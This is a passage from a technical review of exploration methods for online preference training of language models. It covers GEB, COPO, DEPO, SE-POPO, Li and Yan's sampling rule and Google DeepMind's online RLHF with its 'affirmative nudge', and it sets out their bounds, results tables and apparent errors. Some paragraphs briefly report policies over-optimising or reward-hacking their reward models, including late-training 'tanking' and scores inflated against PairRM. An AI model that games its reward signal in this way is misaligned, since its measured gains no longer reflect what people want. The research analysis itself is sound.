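where g decreases as the policy's probability for y increases. They test three choices of g, each up to a constant: −π, 1/π and arctanh(1 − π), which grows like half of log(1/π) as π approaches zero.

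For g = 1/π, the modified reward is −r(x, y) − β log π_ref(y | x), up to a constant. It is high for responses that the reference policy rarely produces, but also for responses with a low fitted reward. GEB therefore lowers the probability of the reference policy's usual responses, which leaves more probability for other responses, rather than raising the estimated rewards of untested ones.

GEB guarantees that the bonus meets a condition, not that regret is bounded. The bonus must push a response's probability up less, or down more, if earlier policies produced that response more often. Formally, the derivative of the bonus with respect to π(y | x) must decrease as the sampling policy's probability increases. Li and colleagues use the reference policy in place of the full history of sampling policies, and every decreasing g then meets the condition. The likelihood term in SELM and XPO, which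 is GEB with g = −log π, also meets it.

With this substitution, GEB cannot distinguish an untested response from one that the reference policy rarely produces but annotators have compared many times. The theory also does not specify how to compute g for long responses. If a model assigns each of 200 tokens a probability of 70%, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³¹. If π is this raw probability, −π would have no effect and 1/π would overwhelm the main loss. One experiment used κ = 50 for −π and 0.05 for 1/π, which makes sense only if the code uses a rescaled probability, such as a per-token average.

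GEB needs no extra model or sampling, so it costs about as much as online DPO. The researchers compared it with other methods in three rounds of training on UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model to label the pairs. They report win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts:

| Method (KL penalty) | Mistral, one run | Llama 3 8B, one run | Mistral, five runs | Llama 3 8B, five runs |
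|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4 | 73.1 | 77.5 ± 1.3 | 72.9 ± 0.9 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 | – | – |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 | – | – |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 | – | – |
| GEB, −π | 81.0 | 74.3 | 80.6 ± 1.0 | 73.9 ± 1.1 |
| GEB, 1/π | 80.0 | 74.8 | 79.7 ± 1.1 | 74.4 ± 0.9 |
| GEB, arctanh | 79.7 | 75.0 | 79.6 ± 1.0 | 74.6 ± 1.0 |

In the repeated runs, GEB beat DPO by two to three points on Mistral and one to two on Llama 3. Across both models and three penalties, 13 of 18 comparisons with DPO had p-values below 0.05, without a correction for multiple tests. GEB also benefited from tuning, since the researchers used the best of five values of κ, a setting DPO doesn't have. They did not repeat the SELM, XPO and VPO runs, and the standard deviation is about one point, so the table does not establish that GEB beats the strongest of those three on either model.

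Results on other benchmarks are mixed. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 scored 25.7 with DPO and 28.3, 26.1 and 24.9 with the three versions of GEB, each in a single run.

To check whether GEB explores, the researchers plotted the reference policy's log-probability for responses sampled in the last round. GEB's responses had lower reference probabilities than DPO's, as intended. The difference could partly reflect longer responses, as with XPO, and the plot does not show whether the responses were new to the annotator. Variety hardly changed, with the share of distinct four-word sequences at 84.2% for DPO and between 84.2% and 84.5% for GEB. GPT-4 rated the responses about equally coherent, so incoherent text does not seem to explain the lower probabilities.

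GEB had its largest gains on mathematics problems that the starting model could not easily solve. The researchers removed every problem that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts, which left about 12,000 for training. They used an automatic checker in place of a preference model and counted a test problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct. On OlympiadBench, DPO solved 57.8% of problems and the GEB versions solved 64.6% to 65.8%. On AIME 2025, DPO solved 23.2% and the GEB versions solved 28.2% to 29.5%. These results fit the expectation that passive exploration struggles most on hard problems, but the researchers report no run-to-run variation for this test.

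They also built a bandit problem with 1,000 responses in which the starting policy rarely produced the best one. Over 5,000 updates, DPO settled on a worse response, while all three versions of GEB found the best one.

### COPO: counting similar responses

GEB uses the reference probability as a stand-in for how well annotators have tested a response. A more direct approach is to count how often the response has appeared. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, do this with a method called COPO. It minimises

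L_DPO(π) − κ · E[1/√(N(x, y) + λ)], with y from π,

where N(x, y) is the number of times that response y to prompt x has appeared in the collected data, and λ is a small constant. With λ = 1, a response contributes 0.71 to the bonus if it has appeared once and 0.10 if it has appeared a hundred times.

The count comes from a standard confidence bound. If the reward is linear in known features, past comparisons confine its parameters to an ellipsoid. An optimistic learner uses the most favourable parameters inside it, which adds an uncertainty term to the objective. If each response has its own separate feature, this term equals the count bonus only for a policy that always gives the same answer. For a random policy, the count bonus is larger, though Bai and colleagues equate the two.

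An exact count is useless for a language model, which almost never produces the same long response twice. COPO therefore estimates N with a coin-flipping network:

1. Whenever a response appears, attach a list of random labels, each +1 or −1.
2. Train a small network to predict these labels from the language model's internal features for the response.
3. Square the predictions and average them.

If a response has appeared m times, the best prediction is the average of m coin flips, and the expected square of that average is 1/m. Similar responses have similar features, so they share counts. The network adds little computation because it has only two hidden layers, with 32 and 20 units, and the language model that supplies its features stays fixed.

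For linear rewards, Bai and colleagues prove a regret bound of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the reward parameters. Unlike VPO's bound, theirs has no exponential factor in 1/β. But the theorem covers the algorithm with the exact confidence bound, not the practical version, which uses a coin-flipping network and replaces the reward model with the DPO loss.

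COPO and SELM share an experimental setup. In each of three rounds, the current model writes one response to each prompt in a third of the UltraFeedback dataset. PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares it with two responses already in the dataset, and the best and worst of the three form the training pair. The newly trained model becomes the next reference policy. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates, adjusted for length, are:

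| Round | Zephyr: DPO | SELM | COPO | Llama 3: DPO | SELM | COPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 26.4 | 30.9 | 31.1 | 33.7 |
| 2 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 27.2 | 33.9 | 33.5 | 34.3 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 24.3 | 26.9 | 33.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |

The two papers report identical figures for DPO and SELM, so these are one set of results. The SELM paper averages them over three runs but doesn't give the variation. Xie and colleagues say such scores can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds. SELM's final leads over DPO, 2.1 and 1.5 points, are smaller than that, as is COPO's lead of 2.4 points on Llama 3. COPO's lead of 4.7 points on Zephyr is larger. On MT-Bench, which has a ten-point scale, COPO finished 0.33 points above DPO on Zephyr and 0.14 above it on Llama 3.

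Most of COPO's lead on Zephyr probably does not come from better exploration. In round 1, all three methods train on responses from the same starting model, so the bonus has not yet changed the data. COPO is already 5.9 points ahead of DPO then, and the lead shrinks in later rounds. The extra term may improve training on existing comparisons, or the settings may differ in some other way.

COPO's bonus also acts only through responses the policy produces. If the policy gives an untested response a probability of 0.02%, that response has almost no weight in the average, however new it is. The count is most useful for choosing between responses the policy already produces fairly often.

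### DEPO: uncertainty from past comparisons

DEPO, from May 2026, measures how well past comparisons cover a new pair, which suits Bradley–Terry because each comparison reveals only a difference in reward. Zhang and colleagues, a different team from SELM's, represent each response by the average of a frozen language model's internal features over its tokens, compressed to 512 numbers. The vector ψ for a pair is the difference between its two responses. Past pairs add up to a matrix

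V = λI + Σ ψᵢψᵢᵀ,

and the uncertainty of a new pair is

b = w · √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ),

where w sets the scale. With λ = 1 and w = 1, a pair in a direction that the learner has never seen has an uncertainty of 1. After 99 comparisons in that direction, the uncertainty falls to 0.1. This is the same square-root rule as COPO's, applied to directions instead of single responses.

In the theoretical version, the bonus is the average of

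σ(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′) + b),

where r̂ is the policy's implied reward, y comes from the policy in training and y′ from a separate sampling policy. This is an optimistic estimate of the probability that y beats y′. The policy can increase it by moving probability to responses that form poorly covered pairs.

Averaging over new samples at every update would be slow, so the practical loss uses stored pairs:

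t · L_DPO(π) − κ · Σ σ(β log(π(y′ᵢ | xᵢ)/π_ref(y′ᵢ | xᵢ)) + bᵢ).

This removes most of the uncertainty term's influence. The policy cannot change bᵢ for a stored pair, so bᵢ affects training only by changing the slope of σ. Zhang and colleagues rescale w so that a typical bᵢ is about 0.02, and adding 0.02 inside σ changes its slope by at most 2%. When the policy equals the reference policy, a larger bᵢ makes the slope slightly smaller, so the least covered pairs produce the weakest updates.

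The sign of the extra term is also puzzling because, as printed, the term raises the probability of y′, whereas the theoretical bonus favours y over y′. The sign may be a misprint, but correcting it would not increase the effect of bᵢ.

DEPO adds a modest amount of computation. It needs the frozen model's features for each response and a 512 × 512 matrix. Each new comparison changes V in only one direction, so a standard formula updates V⁻¹ without inverting the matrix again.

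The theorem bounds preference regret, which compares how often the optimal policy and the learner's policy would beat the sampling policy's response. Apart from a term for the number of candidate rewards and a factor exponential in the reward's size, the bound is of order d√T. The paper also gives a bound of order √(dT/γ) for tasks whose comparisons cover every direction, where γ is the minimum average squared length of ψ in any direction. This second bound can improve on the first only by constants and logarithmic factors, although the researchers present it as an improvement. They assume that ψ has length at most 1, so its average squared lengths in d perpendicular directions sum to at most 1. Therefore γ cannot exceed 1/d, and √(dT/γ) is never smaller than d√T.

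In the experiments, DEPO and the methods compared with it used the same Llama 3 model, prompts, training preference model and number of rounds. Chen and colleagues proposed POPO to remove XPO's exponential dependence on the reward range. The code results come from a separate 7-billion-parameter model.

| Test, after round 3 | DPO | XPO | POPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, prompts like those in training | 72.5 ± 0.7 | 72.9 ± 0.6 | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 74.1 ± 0.5 |
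| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | 91.2 ± 0.5 | 91.6 ± 0.4 | 92.4 ± 0.7 | 92.8 ± 0.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 38.2 ± 0.7 | 40.1 ± 0.7 | 41.6 ± 0.6 |
| MT-Bench | 8.29 ± 0.34 | 8.21 ± 0.41 | 8.38 ± 0.38 | 8.45 ± 0.36 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 57.6 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 62.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 14.5 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 8.7 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.7 |

DEPO's leads over DPO are larger than the stated margins on the first three tests, but the MT-Bench differences are well within them. Its lead over POPO is nearly twice the margin on prompts like those in training, about twice the margin on AlpacaEval 2, and at most about equal to the margin on AlpacaEval prompts. The coding gains on easy and medium problems are large but have no stated margins. Even where DEPO's lead is real, bᵢ has so little effect in the printed loss that the lead is hard to attribute to the uncertainty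 estimates.

The paper's measurements of coverage contradict each other, so they do not settle the matter. The ten directions with the most variation account for 59% of the total for DEPO and 69% for DPO. The paper also reports that the comparisons' effective dimension, which counts how many directions they use about equally, is 81% of the maximum for DEPO and 73% for DPO. But if ten directions hold 59% of the variation, the effective dimension cannot exceed 29 out of 512, or about 6%. At least one set of figures must be wrong, or the researchers computed it differently from their definition. This also weakens the earlier evidence that XPO collects more varied comparisons than DPO.

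### How large the bonuses can grow

The bonuses differ in how far they can move the policy. The likelihood term in SELM and VPO has no upper limit, as with XPO. GEB's limits depend on g. With g = −π, the bonus can change by at most κβ, however far the policy moves. With g = 1/π, the objective has no minimum for any positive κ, because the bonus grows in proportion to 1/π as a response's probability falls, while DPO's loss grows at most like log(1/π). Small weights and short training can hide this problem without removing it.

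COPO's bonus is at most κ/√λ and shrinks as responses accumulate. DEPO's term adds at most κ for each stored pair. In the theory, DEPO's uncertainty also shrinks as data accumulate, but the practical version rescales w every round to keep the typical uncertainty constant.

The researchers behind SELM, GEB, COPO and DEPO all varied the strength of their bonus:

- **SELM:** A very small weight gave results close to DPO's, and a large one lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate. Larger weights also produced responses that PairRM scored higher. Since PairRM supplied the training labels, the policy may have been over-optimising its scores.
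- **GEB:** As described earlier, weights that were too large or too small removed the benefit.
- **COPO:** The final AlpacaEval 2 win rates on Llama 3 were 33.8, 35.5 and 34.8 at weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The largest weight led to more novel responses in the first two rounds, and novelty then fell in the third.
- **DEPO:** At a tenth of the default weight, the win rate on AlpacaEval prompts was 90.2%, a point below DPO's. A weak bonus should give a result close to DPO's or slightly better, so differences of about a point between settings may be noise.

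These tests show that too much exploration can lower the final score, but they do not measure instability. None tracks whether the policy oscillates, how its entropy changes or whether results vary more between runs as the weight increases. COPO's record of novelty over time comes closest, but a fall in novelty could reflect either successful learning or collapse. The language-model experiments also last only three rounds, too few to show whether a policy is cycling.

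## SE-POPO and the choice of which two responses to compare

An exploration bonus changes which responses the policy produces, but what can be learned about them also depends on the responses they are compared with. XPO draws the second response in each comparison from the reference policy. Once the trained policy is much better than the reference, its responses win nearly every time, so the labels provide little new information. Chen and colleagues designed SE-POPO (self-exploring preference-incentive online preference optimisation) to replace the policy that supplies the second response as the trained policy improves.

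### How much a comparison can reveal

Under Bradley–Terry, a response whose reward is higher by Δ wins with probability σ(Δ). As Δ grows, the outcome becomes less informative by two standard measures. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, up to one bit. Fisher information, here σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), measures how precisely Δ can be estimated from the outcome. After n comparisons, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(n × Fisher information).

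| Reward gap | Better response wins | Entropy (bits) | Fisher information | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.250 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.53 | 0.105 | 38 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 1,620 |

When the reward gap Δ is large, the Fisher information is about e^(−Δ), so each extra unit of gap multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 2.7. A gap of 10 requires about 88,000 comparisons.

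Developers seldom need the exact size of a large reward gap, but the difficulty of measuring one matters when the learner has to rank two good responses by comparing each with a weak one. Suppose the good responses have rewards of 6 and 5, and the weak one has a reward of 0. The good responses beat the weak one 99.75% and 99.33% of the time, and it takes about 4,100 comparisons before the difference between those win rates is twice its standard error. If the two good responses are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough.

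Chen and colleagues trace the exponential factor in earlier guarantees to how the proofs convert a bound on the learner's error in win probabilities into a bound on its error in rewards. The conversion divides by the slope of σ at the true reward gap, which can be as small as about e^(−R_max) when rewards span a range R_max.

The learner needs to compare responses that are fairly evenly matched and whose difference it does not already know. An unpredictable outcome alone is not enough, because comparing two copies of the same response gives a 50/50 preference but no information.

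### A partner that improves in stages

SE-POPO repeatedly runs a simpler algorithm, POPO, whose bonus is the policy's own predicted win rate against the partner:

G(π) = E[σ(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′))],

where y comes from π, y′ comes from the partner, and r̂ is the policy's implied reward. Since G uses only a difference in rewards, the free constant that cancels the plain value bonus has no effect here. G also cannot exceed 1. Raising a response's implied lead over the partner from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.007, so the learner has little incentive to exaggerate the reward of a response that it already expects to win.

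The full algorithm works as follows.

1. Use the reference policy as the first partner.
2. Start a new policy at the reference policy.
3. Draw a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from the partner, and record which the annotator prefers.
4. Update the policy by minimising t · L_DPO(π) − κ · G(π), where t is the number of comparisons in this stage.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for T rounds. An even mixture of the stage's policies becomes the next partner.
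6. Return to step 2. After K stages, output the last mixture.

POPO guarantees that, over a long enough stage, its policy beats the partner almost as often as the best response would. The policy can therefore make some progress even when the partner is weak. If the best response's reward is 6 higher than the partner's, it wins 99.75% of the time. A response that wins 10 percentage points less often, or about 90% of the time, still has a reward 2.2 higher than the partner's. The proof needs a gain of only about 1 per stage, so R_max stages, rounded up, bring the partner close to the best response.

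Once the partner is good enough, win rates convert cheaply into rewards. If a response's reward is at most 1 above the partner's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20 · R_max times its shortfall in win probability. The exponential factor is gone, and the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the highest possible reward is of order

d · R_max⁷ · log(N/δ)/ε²,

leaving out logarithmic factors. N is the number of candidate reward functions, d is the number of features that describe the preferences, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. For a reward range of 5, R_max⁷ is about 78,000, while the corresponding factor in XPO's guarantee, e^(4R_max), is about 485 million. For a range of 10, the figures are 10 million and 2 × 10¹⁷. Both bounds omit constants, so these numbers show how the requirements grow and not how many labels a developer would need.

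Unlike XPO's theorem, SE-POPO's is about reward alone, without the KL penalty, so it requires a very small β. The proof leaves an error of order β · R_max³ · log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's probability of the best response. With p = 0.0001 and R_max = 5, keeping that error below 0.1 requires β of about 0.00009, again ignoring constants, whereas the experiments use β = 0.1.

Another assumption is that win probabilities are linear in d known features, which fits awkwardly with Bradley–Terry's nonlinear σ. An appendix replaces d with a more general measure of complexity, but does not estimate it for language models or show that it stays small as the reward range grows. The proof works if the bonus weight κ grows like √(T/d), but the theorem states the reciprocal, for which the proof fails.

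Computing G requires new samples from the policy at every update, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. Their practical bonus drops y and keeps only

κ · E[σ(−β log(π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)))].

Like XPO's likelihood term, this lowers the probability of the partner's responses, but it adds at most κ. The substitution provably preserves the guarantee when β is small enough.

### Two ways to choose an uninformative pair

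In September 2025, Li and Yan proved that the exponential factor in the upper bound reflects a real problem with two common sampling schemes, whatever the weight of the exploration bonus, and is not merely the result of a loose proof.

In their example, the second response in each comparison comes from the reference policy. An ordinary response has reward 0, a good one has reward R_max − 2 and the best one has reward R_max. The reference policy gives each of the two better responses a probability of 1/M, so the second response is nearly always the ordinary one, and both better responses nearly always beat it. Until one of them loses, the best-fitting reward model gives both the maximum reward, and the policy divides its probability evenly between them. A few direct comparisons would distinguish them, since the best response beats the good one 88% of the time.

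With constant probability, this lasts for the smaller of M and e^(R_max)/2 rounds, if β is at most 1 and M is at most e^(R_max/β). The policy falls short by at least a fixed amount in each of those rounds, so regret grows linearly. The proven shortfall is only 0.01 per round, but at β = 0.1 an even split falls short by about 0.93. For R_max = 10, the failure can last about 11,000 rounds if M is at least that large. If M is 1,000, the result covers only 1,000 rounds. An exponentially long failure therefore requires both a wide reward range and a reference policy that hardly ever produces the better responses.

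SE-POPO avoids the problem in this example after its first stage, because the partner becomes an even mixture of the two better responses. Many later pairs then compare those two responses directly.

Drawing both responses from the current policy can also fail. Li and Yan show this for VPO, whose bonus is the best achievable value minus the average reward of a fixed calibration policy. In their example, the reference policy produces three responses equally often. The best has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, and the calibration policy produces the best one more than half the time. The first pair omits the best response with probability 4/9. When that happens, the bonus is largest if the learner assigns the maximum reward to one of the other responses and the minimum to the best one, which lowers the calibration policy's average. The next policy then almost never produces the best response,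 and the annotator keeps comparing the other two.

If β = 0.1 and the learner allows rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall has at least a 16% chance of staying above 1/2 for about 11,000 rounds. Optimism hurts here because the learner is uncertain about one difference but collects data on another. This result depends on the calibration policy. If VPO calibrates with the reference policy, which gives the best response a probability of one third, the example no longer satisfies the proposition's conditions.

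### Comparing the current policy with the previous one

Li and Yan's replacement rule moves the calibration policy and the comparison partner together. In round t, the learner

1. draws one response from the previous policy πₜ₋₁ and one from the current policy πₜ,
2. chooses the reward function r that maximises the log-likelihood of all the comparisons plus κₜ times the best achievable J under r minus πₜ's average reward,
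3. makes the next policy the exact optimum for r.

The bonus favours reward functions under which some response would improve on the current policy. The next policy produces such responses more often, and the next pair compares one of them with a response from the current policy, which tests the learner's optimistic estimate of the difference between them. In the VPO example, if the policy rarely produces the best response, the bonus is now largest when that response has a high reward, so the learner soon tries it.

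The regret is of order

M^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

times a polynomial in the number of responses, R_max and log T. M now stands for the largest factor by which the reference policy favours a clearly worse response over a clearly better one. The bound also has a smaller term that depends on how large a preference counts as clear. The β in both exponents is the ordinary KL weight.

With a small β, the rule tolerates a badly matched reference policy. At β = 0.1, a millionfold mismatch multiplies the bound by only about 4. The bound grows slightly faster than √T, with an exponent of 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.67 at β = 1. Cutting the average shortfall tenfold therefore takes about 130 times as many rounds at β = 0.1 and 1,000 times as many at β = 1.

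Li and Yan conjecture that any method that avoids exponential factors must have a slower rate. The improved greedy-sampling bound from Wang and colleagues is consistent with this, since it grows only logarithmically with T but keeps an exponential factor in 1/β. Ji and colleagues' optimistic algorithm has logarithmic regret without such a factor, and a stronger KL penalty helps it. This does not disprove the conjecture, which is about learning from comparisons, because the algorithm receives a score for each response. But it shows that a strong KL penalty need not slow learning.

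Li and Yan's regret bound holds only for a multi-armed bandit, which has one prompt and a fixed list of responses with nothing linking them. One of its terms grows with the square of the number of responses. For 1,000 responses, the bound is uninformative until about 10¹² rounds, even ignoring constant factors. They did not train a language model, so whether their rule has an advantage there is untested. Their two failure examples are also bandits, but they remain relevant because any general guarantee would have to cover such simple cases. SE-POPO's theorem allows many prompts and lets comparisons of one response inform the learner about others.

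### SE-POPO in language-model training

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model of the same size to supply the labels. They ran each method once. The same reward model judged the win rates below, which are against the starting model. AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench use a different judge.

| Measure | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
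|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts like those in training, round 1 | 62.4 | 62.6 | 62.5 |
| Same, round 2 | 66.6 | 67.3 | 68.2 |
| Same, round 3 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| AlpacaEval prompts, round 1 | 78.1 | 78.3 | 80.0 |
| Same, round 2 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 89.1 |
| Same, round 3 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, round 3 | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
| MT-Bench, round 3 | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average response length, round 3 | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

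SE-POPO scored highest on every quality measure, but it beat XPO by less than a point on both win rates. On prompts like those in training, its lead over DPO appeared only in round 2, as we would expect if better data caused it. On AlpacaEval prompts, it already led DPO by 1.9 points after round 1, when both methods had trained on samples from the same starting model. Its responses were also 9% longer than DPO's after that round. The researchers chose the bonus weights for SE-POPO and XPO by their performance on AlpacaEval, which favours both methods over DPO on that benchmark.

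The SE-POPO paper regards tests scored by the judge used in training as more realistic, because the same people would normally supply the labels and judge the result. Using the same judge is reasonable for measuring how efficiently a method learns a given set of preferences, but it also gives a policy credit for exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

The main motivation for SE-POPO is questions with objectively correct answers, where reward gaps should be widest, but its results are weaker on these questions. On the GSM8K mathematics test, SE-POPO scored 77.6, the same as DPO and below XPO's 78.2. POPO was also slightly behind XPO in Zhang and colleagues' coding experiment.

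None of these comparisons tests the effect of the changing partner, because in the code that Chen and colleagues ran, all three methods draw both responses from the current policy and refresh the reference policy after each round. They differ only in the bonus. SE-POPO's bonus weight was 0.1 in the first round, 0.05 in the second and 0 in the third. At the start of training, the bonus pushed on a response only about a twentieth as strongly as a preference pair did, though this was far stronger than XPO's bonus in its original experiment.

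A separate test used plain iterative DPO and varied the source of the second response in each pair. After two rounds, the win rate was 87.0% when both responses came from the current policy and 86.8% when the second came from the reference policy. After three rounds, the rates were 91.2% and 89.4%. This matches the theory, in which the reference policy becomes a less useful source of comparisons as training proceeds. The paper's table probably swaps the two final average rewards. It lists −2.63 for current-policy pairs and −0.02 for pairs with a reference-policy response, but the paper's discussion implies the reverse, and its main results give −0.02 for DPO with current-policy pairs.

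Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with DEPO and found a smaller difference in the same direction, 92.5% against 91.7%. Their average rewards for the reference partner, −4.09 and −2.63, are identical to those in the earlier DPO test once the apparent swap is corrected, despite the different training method. The second test therefore adds little independent support.

### When both responses depend on the learner

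A fixed partner policy wastes comparisons, but it ensures that every policy is compared against the same one. If the partner is also updated during training, an update changes both responses in later pairs. A response that neither policy produces then disappears from the data, whereas a partner fixed at the reference policy would still produce it occasionally. SE-POPO limits this effect by freezing the partner during each stage, while Li and Yan's partner is only one round behind the current policy.

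Both guarantees assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which beating a strong partner is always progress. When preferences are cyclic, as in the rock-paper-scissors group, training can keep cycling through the same policies even if every stage ends with a policy that beats its partner.

The iterated DPO map gives a rough estimate of how much stability is lost when both responses come from the current policy. With a fixed partner, only about half the responses are on-policy. In the earlier example, making them all on-policy raises the β below which the resting point is unstable from 0.4 to 0.8. A developer who wants better-matched pairs may therefore need a stronger penalty to keep the policy from cycling.

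The experimental code also removes the restraint of a fixed reference policy by updating the reference each round. If every fit were exact, three rounds at β = 0.1 would move the policy as far as one round at β = 0.033, and further rounds would keep weakening the pull towards the original model.

Other methods choose the two responses differently. Nan and colleagues compare responses from a past policy with responses from a separate explorer, and a Google DeepMind method selects the pair whose predicted outcome has the highest variance.

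## Google DeepMind's online RLHF: late collapse and uncertainty-guided queries

In March 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported a tenfold reduction in the number of preference labels needed. Their method updates the models after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the policy generates sixteen responses as usual, and the annotator compares the two about which the reward model is most uncertain. The method explores only through this choice of pair and has no exploration bonus. The team first had to stop online training from collapsing late in the run, which they did by adding a small constant to the policy update.

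### Four algorithms on the same prompts

All four algorithms start from the same 9-billion-parameter model from Gemma, Google's open-weight family. They use about 200,000 training prompts, in batches of 64, with one comparison per prompt. A simulator labels the pairs instead of people, using a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human preference data. Each algorithm is scored by how often its trained policy's responses beat the starting policy's, according to the simulator.

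| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Choice of pair | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | No selection | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Most recently retrained policy | No selection | Every 400 batches, from scratch |
| Online | Current policy | Two of sixteen, at random | Every batch |
| Information-directed | Current policy | The two of sixteen with the most uncertain outcome | Every batch |

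Periodic training restarts from the original model each time and uses all the choices so far. Since 400 batches contain 25,600 choices, it is identical to offline training up to that point. Shorter periods give better results, but the repeated retraining becomes too expensive. The online algorithm avoids this cost by continuing from the current models:

1. Generate sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts, and ask the simulator to compare two of them.
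2. Update the reward model on the 64 choices.
3. Update the policy on the compared pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest predicted rewards.
4. Generate sixteen responses to each of 64 new prompts. Update the policy again, pairing the highest predicted reward with the lowest and the second-highest with the second-lowest.

For each label, the policy therefore generates 32 responses and trains on four pairs, at least two of which were never sent to the simulator. The method uses more computation so that it needs fewer labels, which is sensible when people supply them.

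The reward model makes this possible because it can score unlabelled responses. The team also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, as DPO does. The best version did somewhat better than offline training but clearly worse than the online algorithm. XPO, GEB and the other bonuses tested on language models are added to DPO, so those experiments may have built on a weaker algorithm.

### Online training improves, then tanks

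The team found that earlier online algorithms "tank": the win rate rises for some number of batches and then falls. They compared three remedies.

- **Use an earlier checkpoint.** The developer saves policies during training and deploys one from before the fall. This discards whatever the later labels could have taught the policy, and the developer needs a reliable judge to find the right checkpoint.
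- **Lower the learning rate.** Smaller steps delay the fall, but the policy also learns less from each batch.
- **Add an affirmative nudge.** A small positive constant, ε, goes into every reinforcement signal. The policy then keeps improving at the original learning rate, and it outperforms both alternatives.

The nudge needs almost no computation, but it adds a setting to tune and weakens the push against losing responses.

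Over-optimisation is a more plausible cause of tanking here than cyclic preferences, which are unlikely because the simulator is a reward model, and that rules cycles out. The policy maximises the predictions of a 9-billion-parameter reward model, but the simulator evaluates the result, so the policy can exploit differences between the two. In *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) saw a similar rise and fall when they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model against a fixed reward model. GPT-4's judgements of the policy became less favourable partway through training, which they attributed to reward hacking.

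The DeepMind reward model keeps learning from the policy's latest responses, which should correct some of these errors. The nudge also prevents tanking without changing how the reward model learns. This suggests that the policy update itself is part of the problem, but the nudge could also help by keeping the policy near responses that the reward model scores accurately, and a win-rate curve can't distinguish between these explanations.

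### The update rule

The policy update is a variant of REINFORCE, a classic algorithm that samples a response and changes its log-probability in proportion to a signal of how good it was. Here the signal is the reward model's predicted probability p that response y beats response y′, minus one half. With the nudge, the change in the policy's parameters for the ordered pair (y, y′) is

Δθ = (p − ½ + ε) · ∇log π(y | x) − β · ∇KL(π̄ ‖ π),

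where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The anchor π̄ is a moving average of past policies, and the KL term, summed over the tokens of the response, keeps the policy near it. Since the anchor follows the policy, it limits sudden changes more than gradual drift.

The paper's formula differs slightly from a KL divergence, which sums over every possible next token. At each position, the formula includes only the sampled token, weighted by its probability under π̄. Used as printed, this term would keep raising the probability of likely tokens even when the policy equals its anchor. The team probably computes the full sum, as Abdolmaleki and colleagues do in PMPO, a related algorithm.

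The team applies the update to each pair in both orders. In the reverse order, the predicted preference is 1 − p, so the signal for y′ is ½ − p + ε. Leaving out the anchor, the two updates add up to

(p − ½) · [∇log π(y | x) − ∇log π(y′ | x)] + ε · [∇log π(y | x) + ∇log π(y′ | x)].

The part multiplied by p − ½ raises the preferred response and lowers the other by equal amounts. The part multiplied by ε is a likelihood term that raises both. The team says only that ε is small, so the following figures use 0.05 as an example.

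| Predicted preference for y | Weights on y and y′, no nudge | Weights on y and y′, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.30 and −0.30 | +0.35 and −0.25 |
| 52% | +0.02 and −0.02 | +0.07 and +0.03 |
| 50% | 0 and 0 | +0.05 and +0.05 |

When the predicted preference is 80%, the nudge strengthens the push towards the winner by a sixth and weakens the push against the loser by a sixth. When it is between 45% and 55%, the update reinforces both responses.

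### Why the nudge ought to do nothing

The team demonstrates the benefit of the nudge but does not derive it, and a standard identity makes the benefit surprising. If y is a fresh sample from the exact policy, the average of the nudge's gradient is

E[∇log π(y | x)] = Σ π(y | x) · ∇π(y | x)/π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0.

Suppose a policy gives response A a probability of 90% and response B 10%, with a separate adjustable score for each. Reinforcing a sample of A raises A's score by 0.1, and reinforcing a sample of B lowers A's score by 0.9. A appears nine times as often, so the two effects cancel, and reinforcing everything the policy produces leaves it unchanged on average.

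The nudge's effect must therefore come from some way in which the algorithm departs from using fresh, unselected samples and plain averaging. It does so in several ways, and the explanations that follow are inferences from the update rule, not findings by the team.

The query pair is an unselected sample when it is chosen at random, but not under information-directed exploration. The other three pairs contain responses with unusually high or low predicted rewards. Suppose a policy produces good, middling and bad responses equally often. Sixteen samples almost always include a good one and a bad one, so the selected pair contains one of each. With ε = 0.05, the nudge raises the scores of the good and bad responses by about 0.017 each and lowers the middling one's by 0.033. If the reward model predicts that the good response wins 80% of the time, the preference part of the update lowers the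 bad response's score by 0.30, and the nudge offsets about 6% of that.

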